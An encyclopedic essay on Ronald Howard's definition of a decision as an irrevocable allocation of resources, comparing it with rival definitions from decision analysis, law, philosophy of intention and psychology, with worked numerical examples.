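# Ronald Howard's definition of a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources

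## Ronald Howard and his definition

Ronald Howard (1934–2024), an American engineer who helped found decision analysis, defined a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources. A resource is anything scarce that a choice can use up, including health and reputation as well as money and time. Under this definition, a person decides only when they act in a way that uses up something they cannot fully get back, not when they make up their mind.

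In *Foundations of Decision Analysis* (2016), Ronald Howard and Ali Abbas explain the idea with the example of someone who announces that they have decided to lose weight. For Howard and Abbas, the decision comes at the first meal where the person doesn't order their usual dessert, not at the announcement. The person may give up the diet the next day, but they can't change what they did at that meal. In ordinary English, people use the word more loosely and say that someone "decided to diet" even if that person has eaten dessert every night since.

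### Howard and decision analysis

Howard was the son of immigrants from Northern Ireland and went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a scholarship from the aircraft maker Grumman. He earned degrees in economics and electrical engineering there, and a doctorate in 1958 for work on dynamic programming, a mathematical method for finding the best sequence of choices over time. He came to Stanford as a visitor in 1964, joined the faculty in 1965 and, according to Stanford Engineering's *Ronald Howard, a seminal figure in the field of decision analysis*, never left.

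A practical question led Howard to name his field. Matheson (2026), in *Engineering Good Decisions*, a tribute written with three of Howard's other associates, recalls that an executive at a seminar Howard gave at General Electric asked whether the theory could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course," then spent the night wondering how. According to Shachter and Derby's memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, he considered calling the new practice "decision engineering" but chose "decision analysis" because he wanted no hint of manipulation. He put the term into print in his 1966 paper, *Decision Analysis: Applied Decision Theory*. Howard Raiffa of Harvard, the field's other main founder, lists it in his memoir *Decision Analysis* (2002) as the first published paper to refer to the subject.

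A decision analyst works from a client's alternatives, information and preferences among the possible results. The information includes probabilities for whatever the client does not know, and the analyst uses logic to combine all of this into a recommended action. Howard described the practice as "the logical illumination of decision problems", a phrase that Parnell and Bresnick (2013), in *Introduction to Decision Analysis*, quote alongside several rival descriptions. Decision analysis is normative, meaning that it aims to work out how people should choose, given what they believe and want, rather than to describe how they usually do. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, called this distinction central and resisted attempts to blur it. He also took a probability to express one person's state of knowledge, a view he owed to the physicist Edwin Jaynes and to Laplace. Two clients with different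 information can therefore get different advice about the same problem, and the advice can be good in both cases.

In a hypothetical example, a fruit grower has a crop worth $20,000 and puts the chance of a killing frost tonight at 30 percent. Heaters would save the whole crop but use $2,000 of fuel. The grower's probability-weighted loss without them is 0.3 × $20,000, or $6,000, compared with a certain loss of $2,000 with them. A grower who cares only about average returns should therefore light the heaters. If the grower does so and the night stays mild, a neighbour with the same crop, forecast and aims who left the heaters off ends up $2,000 better off.

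Decision analysts say that the grower decided well and the neighbour badly. For Parnell and Bresnick, a good decision fits the person's preferences, alternatives and assessment of the uncertainties, while a good outcome is an event the person likes. The grower controlled the heaters but not the weather, so the neighbour was just lucky. Parnell and Bresnick still expect consistently good decisions to produce more good outcomes than bad decisions would, so a long record of results is worth studying. If frost arrives on most of the nights to which the grower gives a 30 percent chance, something is wrong with the grower's probabilities, but one mild night is very little evidence. Organisations nevertheless often pay people by results, and Spetzler, Winter and Meyer point out in *Decision Quality* (2016) that this makes it financially risky for a manager to act at all.

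Howard's definition also identifies when a decision was made, which the analyst must know to judge the grower by what the grower knew at the time rather than by the outcome. The grower may have resolved at supper to light the heaters, but could still have read a newer forecast at ten o'clock and left them off. The grower could not take back the fuel once it burned, so the relevant knowledge is what the grower had when lighting the heaters.

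### How the wording changed

In *What is a decision* (2026), Warren Powell, an emeritus professor at Princeton who has spent his career on mathematical models of decisions, dates the phrase "an irrevocable allocation of resources" to Howard's 1966 paper. Parnell and Bresnick, in the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, cite Howard's 1988 article instead. Howard could have used the phrase in both, but the earlier date relies on Powell's account.

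Whichever date is right, Howard's definition had few competitors. Powell searched for definitions of "decision" and found hardly any. He quotes a 1969 article, *What Is a Decision*, in which Samuel Eilon complained that most books on management and decision theory never defined the term. Eilon drew on the philosopher Harald Ofstad, who had written in 1961 that to make a decision is to judge what one ought to do after deliberating on alternative courses of action. By Ofstad's definition, the dieter has decided as soon as they make that judgment, whatever they then eat at dinner. Howard's original phrase has an allocation of resources in place of Ofstad's deliberation and alternatives.

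The textbook with Abbas, which came out in January 2015 with a 2016 copyright date, partly closed that gap. Howard and Abbas require a choice between at least two alternatives, and the choice must still involve "an irrevocable allocation of resources". Powell notes that the early version did not require alternatives and that the addition agrees with Ofstad. The short form is still in use, and Parnell and Bresnick set it apart from their text for emphasis.

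The extra words matter because people can lose resources for good in many ways without making a decision. If a pickpocket takes a wallet with $200 in it and the owner never gets the money back, the owner has chosen nothing. The short form could handle this case if "allocation" implies somebody who allocates, because the decision would then be the thief's. That reading works less well for a passenger who spends two hours on a train stopped between stations. She is the one spending the time, in the ordinary sense of the word, and she can't get it back, but she has no alternative. The 2015 wording explicitly excludes her case.

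### The parts of the definition

"Choice" requires "alternatives", but a person can have alternatives without choosing among them. Powell gives the example of a driver who follows the route that Google Maps recommends. He uses it to criticise a different textbook definition, by David Skinner, which does not mention alternatives and so would count the driver as deciding. The driver has alternatives, since he could turn off at any junction, but Howard's wording does not settle whether he chooses among them or just drives. Howard's teaching does show why he cared about the question. He said that people can change their future lives only through their decisions, and that otherwise "you're not the wind; you're the leaf in the wind". Ross Shachter, a Stanford colleague, told Stanford Engineering that engineers learned from Howard to recognise "which things are actual choices and which are not under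 their control".

An alternative can be not doing something. Howard and Abbas count choosing not to fasten a seat belt before driving as a decision, and the dieter in their example decides by not ordering something.

That second case also stretches the meaning of "resources." A dieter who skips dessert saves money but uses up that evening's opportunity to eat it, which will not return. A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt accepts a small extra risk of death for the length of the trip, even if the driver arrives unhurt and seems to have lost nothing. Howard thought that people could and should put a price on such risks, and he introduced the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of dying, for this purpose. With risk included, the definition covers much more than budgets, but "resource" then comes close to meaning anything a person might care about losing.

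Parnell and Bresnick describe a company that wants to buy a product or service. The company makes its decision when it signs a legally binding contract, not when its staff begin to think about the purchase, because the signature obliges it to hand over resources, usually dollars, to the supplier. The managers can still change their minds, but they may then have to pay a cancellation fee. "Irrevocable" therefore cannot mean that the whole sum is unrecoverable, and Howard and Abbas say explicitly that an allocation may be irrevocable in whole or in part.

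Howard and Abbas support the definition with the history of the word. "Decide" comes from a Latin verb meaning "to cut off", and in their view a person who signs a contract or starts down an expert ski run has cut off some possible futures and opened others, while a person who is still thinking has not. The etymology illustrates the definition well but is a weak argument for it, partly because the meanings of words change over time. Ofstad could also cite the same Latin verb, since somebody who reaches a verdict after long deliberation has cut off the deliberation. Howard and Ofstad disagree about whether deciding ends a train of thought or a set of possible futures, and the etymology is compatible with both views.

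### The dispute over decision language

Howard's care over this word was part of a longer effort to reform the vocabulary of his field. In *The Foundations of Decision Analysis Revisited* (2007), he argued that most decisions come from thought and conversation rather than computation, so people need clear distinctions to think with. *Speaking of Decisions* (2004), his fullest statement of this effort, proposed restricting the language of decision analysis to terms that are accurate, familiar and fundamental. He wanted to replace "dependence" with "relevance", "expectation" with "e-value" and "utility" with "u-value", and to drop "subjective probability" and "states of nature".

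Howard objected, for example, to the term "expected value". The expected value of one roll of a die is 3.5, but nobody should expect to roll a 3.5. Howard thought such a phrase was inherently misleading, and that analysts avoid misunderstanding it only because of their training.

The journal *Decision Analysis* published replies from four colleagues. *Precise Decision Language* (Smith, 2004) gave the most detailed of the objections discussed here. James Smith had studied under Howard and watched the vocabulary develop for 18 years, yet he still translated it in his head. He agreed that language should be plain and precise, but he thought Howard had neglected the need for people to share it. Decision analysts constantly borrow concepts from economics, statistics and engineering, and renaming them confuses students and cuts analysts off from other researchers. "Measure", Howard's substitute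 for "random variable", already has a technical meaning in the mathematics underlying probability. "E-value" means nothing to a newcomer, whereas "probability-weighted average" describes exactly how to calculate it.

Smith conceded part of the problem with "dependence." Statisticians call rain and umbrellas dependent because learning about one changes the probability of the other, and students hear this as a claim that umbrellas cause rain. But Smith wrote that it sounds just as odd to say that umbrellas are relevant to rain. He proposed keeping the old word and explaining that the probabilities depend on the information, even though the rain does not depend on the umbrellas.

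Craig Kirkwood came to a similar view. In *Prospects for a Decision Language* (2004), he argued that many of Howard's concepts are older than decision analysis or widely used outside it, and that other fields will not change their terms to match. He thought a private vocabulary would probably bring too little benefit to justify the isolation. Keeney (2004), in *Communicating About Decisions*, was more concerned with clients. He advised analysts to agree with clients on usage and often to use words the clients already know.

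Smith went through the disputed terms one by one, including "option", but the definition of a decision was not among them. Nor is it among the topics that Howard listed for further discussion in his *Response to Comments on Howard (2004)*. This does not show agreement with the definition. A plausible reason it was not disputed is that Smith argued for deferring to established technical terms, and there was hardly one for "decision". Powell observes that mathematicians and engineers mostly introduce a symbol for the decision, such as *x* in mathematical programming or *u* in control engineering, and go on to the model without saying what a decision is.

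Howard's usage differs from everyday English, in which people decide things long before they commit resources to them. Even writers who accept his definition sometimes revert to the everyday sense. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer insist that nobody has truly made a decision until they have irrevocably allocated resources to carrying it out. Four sentences later, they describe "deciding" to buy a particular house as thinking and signing the contract as doing.

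## When a decision has been made

Howard and Abbas place the moment of decision at the point when "changing your mind costs something". In their example, an employee writes an angry resignation email to the boss. The employee can delete the draft with little consequence, so they make the decision when they hit "send", which starts a chain of events that is difficult or impossible to reverse.

Irrevocability comes in degrees, because someone who changes their mind rarely loses everything they committed, as the cancellation fee in Parnell and Bresnick's example shows. It also varies from one resource to another. Howard and Abbas point out that someone who is only thinking about where to go on holiday has already spent time they can't recover, but has not yet committed any money.

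### Revocable at a cost

*Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) defines a decision as a commitment of resources "that is revocable only at some cost". In most cases this definition and Howard's describe the same facts differently, although they seem to contradict each other because an irrevocable allocation can't be revoked at all. If a $400 ticket has a $150 cancellation fee, then $150 of the fare is irrevocable under Howard's definition, while the whole purchase is revocable for $150 under McNamee and Celona's.

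Howard's definition and McNamee and Celona's differ when no payment can restore the earlier position. A novelist who burns the only copy of a manuscript has clearly made a decision, and Howard's definition covers it. Read strictly, McNamee and Celona's "revocable only at some cost" excludes it, though they presumably did not intend that.

In GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making*, Tom Spradlin of the Decision Analysis Society compares a decision to writing a cheque and delivering it to the payee. He calls a decision irrevocable, "except that a new decision may reverse it". This exception barely weakens Howard's definition, because reversing a decision usually takes resources too. Someone who pays $150 to cancel a ticket has made two decisions and does not get the fee back.

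### A trip booked in advance

Suppose in April a traveller books a $400 flight for late June and a $600 hotel room. The airline keeps $150 if she cancels before departure and the full $400 if she misses the flight. The hotel lets her cancel for free until 1 June and refunds nothing after that.

| When she gives up the trip | Lost on the flight | Lost on the hotel | Total lost | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
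| After booking, up to 1 June | $150 | $0 | $150 | $850 |
| After 1 June, before departure | $150 | $600 | $750 | $250 |
| After missing the flight | $400 | $600 | $1,000 | $0 |

Booking the trip commits only $150, even if the full $1,000 leaves her bank account that day. If she does nothing and lets 1 June pass, she commits another $600, which is the largest of the three decisions in money terms. If she then deliberately stays at home on the day of the flight, she gives up the last $250.

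Howard and Abbas require a choice between alternatives, so the reason for her inaction matters. If she remembers the hotel's deadline and keeps the room, she has decided. If a closed motorway makes her miss the flight, she loses $250 without deciding anything, like the owner of the stolen wallet. If she forgets about 1 June, Howard's wording leaves it unclear whether she has decided, as it does for the driver who follows Google Maps. She had the alternative of cancelling and lost $600 by not taking it, but she never compared cancelling with keeping the room.

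McNamee and Celona also hold that doing nothing commits resources, because the person has rejected an opportunity. In their main example, the president of a company called Positronics is uneasy about his "decision" to bid $500,000 for a contract to build an instrument. McNamee and Celona point out that he has not decided, because he has not submitted the bid. They give the bid a 65 percent chance of beating the rival company's and put the average cost of the work at $400,000. Winning would therefore bring an average profit of $100,000, so the bid's expected profit is 0.65 × $100,000, or $65,000. If the president chooses the alternative of not bidding, Positronics spends no money on the contract but gives up a prospect worth $65,000 on average.

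### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is a cost that a person has already incurred and can't recover. Under Howard's definition, committing the resources already spent was an earlier decision, and continuing with a plan is a new decision about the resources that remain.

At each stage, the traveller should compare the trip's value to her with the money she could keep or get back by not going. Leaving aside extra spending such as meals, the trip must be worth at least $1,000 to her before she books. Just before the hotel's deadline she could get $850 back, so she should keep the booking if she values the trip at more than $850. After the deadline, she could get back only $250. If a bad weather forecast then cuts the trip's value to $200, she should cancel and take the $250, even if she hates to waste the other $750. If the forecast cuts it to $500, she should go, although she would not have paid $1,000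 for a trip of that value.

Ignoring sunk costs can favour carrying on, though people usually bring them up to warn against spending more on a failing project. Macmillan's *Sunk Costs*, a passage from an economics textbook, describes a driver who has paid $250 for brake pads on a car whose repairs will total $1,750, including the pads. A replacement car costs $1,600, so a driver who knew the full bill at the start should have bought the replacement. After the $250 is spent, the remaining repairs cost $1,500, so finishing them is cheaper than buying the replacement.

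IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) disputes part of the standard advice. It accepts that Britain and France wasted money by continuing to fund the Concorde airliner despite mounting evidence that it could never be profitable, but argues that sticking with a past decision can create stability. This is compatible with treating the continuation as a new decision, because any stability would come in the future. A person can count it as a benefit of carrying on without counting the money already spent.

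### The cost of thinking

Howard's definition stays useful if we ask which resource a person has allocated. Otherwise it seems to cover almost everything people do, since they are always spending time they cannot get back. Somebody who spends an evening comparing hotels has decided to use the evening that way, but has not decided to spend $600 on a room. However, this also means that "Has she decided?" has no complete answer until somebody says what she might have decided to spend.

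Thinking can itself use up valuable time. Eric Horvitz, then a researcher at Stanford, applied this point to artificial intelligence in his 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. He described a decision or action as "an irrevocable allocation of valuable resources". He did not cite Howard for the phrase, but he thanked him at the end of the paper for feedback on the research.

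Horvitz was interested in programs that advise doctors. Calculating exact probabilities from many interrelated symptoms can take an amount of computing that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and a patient may need treatment long before the program finishes. The program therefore has to decide when to stop. Horvitz's answer was the net value of computation:

*net value of computation = expected improvement in the value of the action − cost of the extra computing*

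The harm done by delay also counts against further computing. The program should keep computing only if some additional amount of computing has a positive net value. Otherwise, it should act on what it has. Horvitz credited the underlying idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 distinguished rationality that ignores the time and effort of reasoning from rationality that takes them into account.

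Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, called the same quantity the expected value of computation (EVC). When the cost of computing can simply be subtracted from the value of the result, they wrote it as:

EVC(*r*′) = [Σ *u*ₒ(*v*′) *p*(*v*′ | *r*′) − *u*ₒ(*v*)] − [*u*ᵢ(*r*′) − *u*ᵢ(*r*)]

Here *v* describes the program's present result and *r* the time and other resources it has used so far, while *v*′ and *r*′ describe the same things after more computing. The function *u*ₒ gives the value of acting on a result, and *u*ᵢ gives the value lost by using the resources. The result of more computing is uncertain, so the formula adds up the values of all possible results *v*′, each weighted by its probability.

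In the 1989 paper's example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress, or she may be in respiratory failure and need a mechanical ventilator. If doctors ventilate her needlessly, they may struggle to wean her off the machine, and she could face a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. If they fail to ventilate her when she needs it, she could have a cardiac arrest. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold that depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. It can refine its estimate of that probability, but if she is in respiratory failure, treatment loses value the longer she waits.

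Suppose another minute of computing would improve the expected outcome by 5 points, on an invented scale, and the delay would reduce it by 2. The net gain is 3 points, so the program should continue. If the following minute would add only 1 point and the delay would again subtract 2, the program should make its recommendation, unless a longer calculation would more than make up the loss. A program that looks only one minute ahead could stop too early, because some calculations yield little until they are nearly complete.

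Horvitz's 1987 paper dealt with this by comparing all possible stopping times. For a similar patient, he drew a curve showing the value of the program's advice over time. The value first rises as the program's estimate becomes more precise, then falls when the delay does more harm than the added precision does good. The program should stop at the peak. If the patient's oxygen falls critically low, a method that makes faster progress at first may be better than one that eventually gives a more precise answer. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored rule that needs almost no computing may be best. Horvitz drew these curves to illustrate the reasoning and did not fit them to patient data.

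Working out the net value of computation also takes time, as does working out whether that is worth doing. Horvitz recognised that a program could repeat this reasoning forever, and expected that designers would often have to limit it with a rule of thumb. His formula would give the same answer without Howard's definition, but the definition makes it clear that a program that continues to compute is still making a choice, because it is using up time in which doctors could have treated the patient.

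### How large the reversal cost must be

Even once the resource is identified, it is unclear how much someone must lose by changing their mind for the allocation to count as irrevocable. On a literal reading, a one-cent cancellation fee is enough. Howard and Abbas seem to require a larger loss, because they say the employee with the unsent email can back out with "little consequence" rather than none, but they don't say how much larger. An analyst can often do without a threshold by including what would be lost in the comparison, as the traveller does with her refunds. A threshold matters more when somebody needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a decision has been made.

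American courts have faced this problem in environmental law, where a key phrase resembles Howard's, perhaps by coincidence. The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, as amended to 2025, requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement on major actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve. Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023, and GovInfo's *Title 42* has the older wording without it. Courts have used the phrase to set a deadline for the environmental review, which an agency must carry out before it makes such a commitment.

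The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) concerned an agency that signed an agreement before preparing an environmental assessment. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state, had a 1,500-year tradition of whaling but had stopped in the 1920s. After the government took the local grey whales off the endangered species list in 1994, the tribe asked it to seek a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) agreed in writing to make the request. It did not prepare an environmental assessment until the following year, and it issued the final version four days after signing a second, similar agreement.

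Two of the three judges ruled that the assessment came too late because the "point of commitment" was the agreement of March 1996. If NOAA had later found that whaling would significantly affect the environment, it might have had to break its contract. It could have avoided this by making its promise conditional on the review. The majority contrasted the agreement with a tentative Forest Service schedule in another case, which was not a commitment because the agency could still change it.

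Judge Andrew Kleinfeld accepted the test but dissented on how to apply it, though he conceded the issue was close. He argued that NOAA still had to issue regulations before the Makah could hunt whales, and that the second agreement did not oblige it to do so. He also thought no court could force NOAA to perform the contract, and found it hard to imagine one awarding damages. In his view, governments change policy continually, even if the Makah might reasonably have seen a change as a betrayal.

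The majority was concerned with whether NOAA was still free to refuse, and Kleinfeld with whether anything still prevented the tribe from whaling. By Howard's test, NOAA had made a decision in March 1996 if backing out would have damaged its reputation with the Makah, since reputation is a resource. That doesn't show that the majority read the statute correctly, because Congress may have meant a commitment much harder to reverse than Howard did. The majority also ordered the government to suspend the agreement and begin the review again, so a court could halt even the commitment that the majority called irreversible.

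## Intentions, plans and commitments

Many philosophers of action place a decision earlier than Howard does. They hold that deciding is the mental act of forming an intention, and that it is over as soon as the intention exists. Joshua Shepherd lists Harry Frankfurt, John Searle and several others who hold this view in *Deciding as Intentional Action* (2014). Alfred Mele, whose version Shepherd calls widely adopted, describes the act in *Free Will and Science* (2011) as "executive assent to a first-person plan of action". It takes only a moment, unlike the deliberation that may precede it.

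Mele thinks some intentions begin without a decision. In his example, Al unlocks his office door every morning out of habit. He intends to unlock it, but he has no doubt about what to do, so he makes no decision. If he heard a fight inside and paused to consider walking away, he would have to decide. His view settles two cases that Howard's wording leaves open. The driver who follows Google Maps without wondering whether to turn off has not decided, and neither has the traveller who forgets her hotel's deadline.

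Howard and Mele mostly agree about decisions to do something at once. Shepherd describes the basketball player Magic Johnson, who had an open shot with six seconds left in a 1987 championship game and decided not to take it. By waiting, he used up four seconds and the open shot almost as soon as he formed the intention. Howard and Mele disagree about decisions to do something later. If Al decides today to phone Beth tomorrow evening, Mele counts that as a decision today, but Howard would say that Al has not yet allocated anything to the call.

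Ofstad's definition, which Powell quotes, can put the decision earlier still, because it requires only a judgment about what one ought to do. Al might judge that he ought to phone Beth and still not settle on doing it. Philosophers disagree about whether people can knowingly decide against their own best judgment. If they can, judging and intending are different events, and Al's decision to phone could be placed at the judgment, the intention or the irrevocable allocation of resources.

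Rex Brown, a decision analyst for some 50 years, had an arthritic hip replaced, and his surgeon told him to avoid jolting it for a while. "I fully concurred, but did not act on my decision," Brown writes in *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (2012). Two months later he took a high-impact aerobics class, which dislodged the new hip, and 20 years on he still limped painfully. Brown calls his agreement with the surgeon a decision, as most English speakers would. In Howard's sense it was an intention, and Brown made the decision that mattered when he joined the class.

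Howard's usage has a practical advantage here, because someone who regards a resolution as a decision already made may forget to ask how likely they are to keep it. Brown illustrates his thinking before the operation with a 10 percent chance of needing a second one if he avoided jolts and a 50 percent chance if he did not. He put the chance of jolts at 20 percent, which gives an overall risk of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50, or 18 percent. He later blamed wishful thinking for his confidence that he would be careful. If he had put the chance of jolts at 50 percent, his estimate of the overall risk would have been 30 percent.

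### What an intention can do

The case for the philosophers' usage is that intentions are very useful before anyone spends anything. Michael Bratman developed this idea in his 1987 book on intention and planning, and summarised it in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He asks why people form intentions for the future when they could decide each matter as it arises. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and there may be too little when they need to act. Another is that people need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times.

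In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to reach the airport. He could take a limousine in the afternoon, but he plans to meet an old friend then, so he compares a taxi with a bus. His spouse can plan to meet him when he lands. His intentions determine which question he considers and which answers he ignores, though he may not have paid for anything yet.

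Bratman agrees with Howard that such intentions are "not irrevocable". But he argues that they must be fairly stable to be useful, and that it can be reasonable to stick to one even when reconsidering would change it. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she would switch to the concert and gain $10 worth of enjoyment, but she would also have to rework her evening, which she would pay $15 to avoid. So she does better not to reconsider. Horvitz used the same subtraction to tell a program when to stop computing, though Bratman thinks that people seldom calculate and mostly rely on habits about when to reconsider.

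This creates a difficulty for Howard, who says a decision occurs when changing one's mind "costs something". If changing one's mind about the theatre costs $15, the intention itself seems to qualify as a decision. Howard could reply that most of the loss comes from other things people do because of the intention. If Bratman turns down a dinner invitation for Sunday, he gives up the dinner, but turning it down is a separate decision. If his spouse drives to the airport and he isn't there, he loses some of her trust. If nobody else knows about an intention, and its owner hasn't yet acted or made other plans because of it, dropping it takes little more than the effort of thinking again.

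Some philosophers reject the division between intending and acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a view, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, on which anyone who intends to do something is already doing it, however little progress they have made. The entry objects that buying flour and eggs to bake with differs from turning on the oven the following week, and that a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow needs no preparation. Howard's definition separates these stages, since the baker has decided to spend money on eggs but not yet to spend an afternoon baking.

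### Powell's objection about planning

Powell objects that Howard's definition, which was meant to exclude people who are only thinking about a choice, also excludes planning. Google Maps chooses among many possible routes but may change the route as traffic changes, so its choice commits nobody. A linear programme, which calculates the best mix of activities within fixed limits, also commits nobody to its result.

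Suppose a furniture maker has 40 hours of labour and 60 boards for the week. A chair takes 2 hours and 2 boards and earns $50, while a table takes 2 hours and 4 boards and earns $80. If she makes *c* chairs and *t* tables, she wants to maximise 50*c* + 80*t* while keeping 2*c* + 2*t* at or below 40 and 2*c* + 4*t* at or below 60. The best answer is 10 chairs and 10 tables, which use all the labour and wood and earn $1,300. Specialists in optimisation call *c* and *t* decision variables, but under Howard's definition she does not make a decision about the wood until she cuts it.

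Powell proposes that a decision is "information we control". He distinguishes two kinds of new information that can change what someone knows: decisions, which that person controls, such as the number of tables to make, and information that arrives from outside, such as a customer's order. A person or a computer makes the decision first, and it may be carried out later or not at all. Edward Banfield took a similar position about plans in *Ends and Means in Planning*, where he defined a plan as a decision about a course of action.

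In *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2018), the computer scientist Jan Bergstra also connects decisions with information, but he distinguishes the decision, which is an act, from its outcome, which is a piece of storable information such as a plan or a command. Other people may then put the outcome into effect. He also warns against inferring a decision from what happened afterwards. People may evacuate a building in an emergency without anyone having decided on an evacuation, even though an observer would naturally speak of "the evacuation decision".

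The best reply to Powell is that a plan turns into decisions as somebody carries it out. Suppose the furniture maker finishes three tables and then learns that nobody wants any more. She has 34 hours and 48 boards left, so she makes 17 chairs instead of 10. She decided on three tables, and the other seven were a forecast of what she would do. A driver likewise commits himself to the recommended route one junction at a time. Decision analysts treat plans this way when they draw a decision tree, a diagram of choices and uncertain events in order. The later choices in the tree are decisions the client expects to face but may never reach.

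This reply answers the charge that Howard's definition leaves out plans, but Powell still has a point. The furniture maker cut wood for tables on Monday because the whole week's plan favoured them, so she had to choose a plan before she had a good reason to cut anything. Howard's vocabulary has no convenient word for what she chose. Powell also notes that the definition leaves out decisions about how to decide, such as how heavily a route-finding program should penalise tolls. The person who sets that penalty may affect thousands of journeys without committing any particular car to a road.

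Powell's definition is so broad that a student who solves the furniture problem for homework makes a decision about tables nobody will build, because the student controls the answer. Anyone who wants to know whether the 60 boards are still available needs Howard's distinction, whatever they call it. Powell seems to accept this, since he lists a committed choice, as opposed to a plan, as one of five legitimate meanings of "decision".

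### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a case in which a payment depends on an intention alone. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you do. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and you are free to change your mind after you receive the money.

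Intending to drink the toxin sounds easy, but by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill for a day. You know this at midnight, and if you expect to change your mind in the morning, you don't really intend to drink. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, any more than they can believe whatever they like, because their reasons for acting constrain their intentions as evidence constrains their beliefs.

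On Mele's account, this means that people can't always decide at will. If deciding to drink is forming the intention to drink, then someone who can't form the intention can't decide, even for $1 million. This is awkward for anyone who thinks people fully control their decisions, but it doesn't refute the account. Kavka says there would be no puzzle if intentions were simply decisions and decisions were acts of will that people fully controlled.

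Howard's definition has no trouble with Kavka's toxin puzzle, because under it nobody decides to drink the toxin until they drink it. The definition also explains why the billionaire's contract rules out commitments. Kavka imagines a son who suggests "irreversible arrangements", such as a legal agreement to give all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin. That agreement would give you an excellent reason to drink, so you could easily intend to. The billionaire forbids such arrangements, as well as hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the relevant facts, so that only a bare intention can win the prize.

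Yet the puzzle also counts against dismissing intentions as mere talk. Whether a person can form this one determines whether they get $1 million, though either way they have allocated nothing by midnight. David Gauthier thought a rational person could form it. In a passage that Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, he argues that it can be rational to bind oneself to an action and then carry it out, even at a loss, if one still expects to end up better off than with no such resolve. By this reasoning, a rational person forms the intention and drinks the toxin, because $1 million with a day of illness is better than no money and no illness.

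Ken Levy rejects this in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009). He argues that Gauthier has not ruled out that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. The intention could then be rational while the drinking is not. Levy also denies that an intention is a promise to oneself that one must keep. In Howard's terms, whether to drink in the afternoon is a new decision, and it no longer affects whether one gets the $1 million. Gauthier would say that someone who reasons this way in the afternoon could never have won the money.

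In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992), Mele looks for a person who could win without being persuaded that drinking is worthwhile. He imagines Ted, who lives under the control of an evil genius. The genius always makes Ted drink any non-fatal toxin nearby unless Ted is going to drink it deliberately. Ted reasons that he will drink the toxin anyway, so he may as well intend to. Most people fail because they expect not to drink, but Ted doesn't expect that. If Ted succeeds, he intends to drink without having any reason to drink. He may also have decided, in Mele's sense, to do something he can't avoid. Howard requires alternatives, and Ted has none that would let him avoid drinking the toxin.

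### How far intentions change behaviour

Psychologists have measured how well intentions predict what people do. Prestwich and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, report a review by Paschal Sheeran that pooled 422 studies with 82,107 participants. On average, intentions accounted for 28 percent of the variation in behaviour, a large share by the standards of psychology. But these studies were correlational. People who already run every week tend to say they intend to run, so habit could produce both the intention and the running.

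Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore collected 47 experiments for *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). In each, researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their later behaviour with a control group's. According to McDermott (2016), the treatments raised average intentions by 0.66 standard deviations relative to the control groups (*d* = 0.66) and changed average behaviour by 0.36 (*d* = 0.36). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher on intention than about 75 percent of the control group, but higher on behaviour than only about 64 percent. With no effect, both figures would be 50 percent.

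Intentions therefore seem to matter, but a change in intention produces a much smaller change in behaviour. How much smaller is uncertain, as McDermott reports that a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau (2012) contrasts with Webb and Sheeran's finding. In *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) write that statistical simulations also indicate that changing people's intentions does not guarantee that their behaviour will change.

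The form of the intention also matters. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, names a situation and the action to take in it. Someone who intends to exercise more might resolve, "If it is Tuesday and I have finished work, I will go straight to the pool." In *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 independent tests of such plans and found that the plans helped people to get started and improved their success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. The 0.65 figure is not directly comparable with Webb and Sheeran's 0.36, because the two reviews pooled different treatments and outcomes.

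If-then plans are the best evidence that Howard's definition leaves out something important. The swimmer has paid for nothing and can stay at home on Tuesday without penalty, yet people who make such plans are more likely to do what they intend. Bratman's theory offers a possible explanation, which is that the plan specifies the when, where and how that a general intention leaves open. Still, it would be a mistake to treat her plan as equivalent to a swim. Researchers could discover the gap between intention and behaviour only by measuring the two separately, and Howard's definition keeps them separate.

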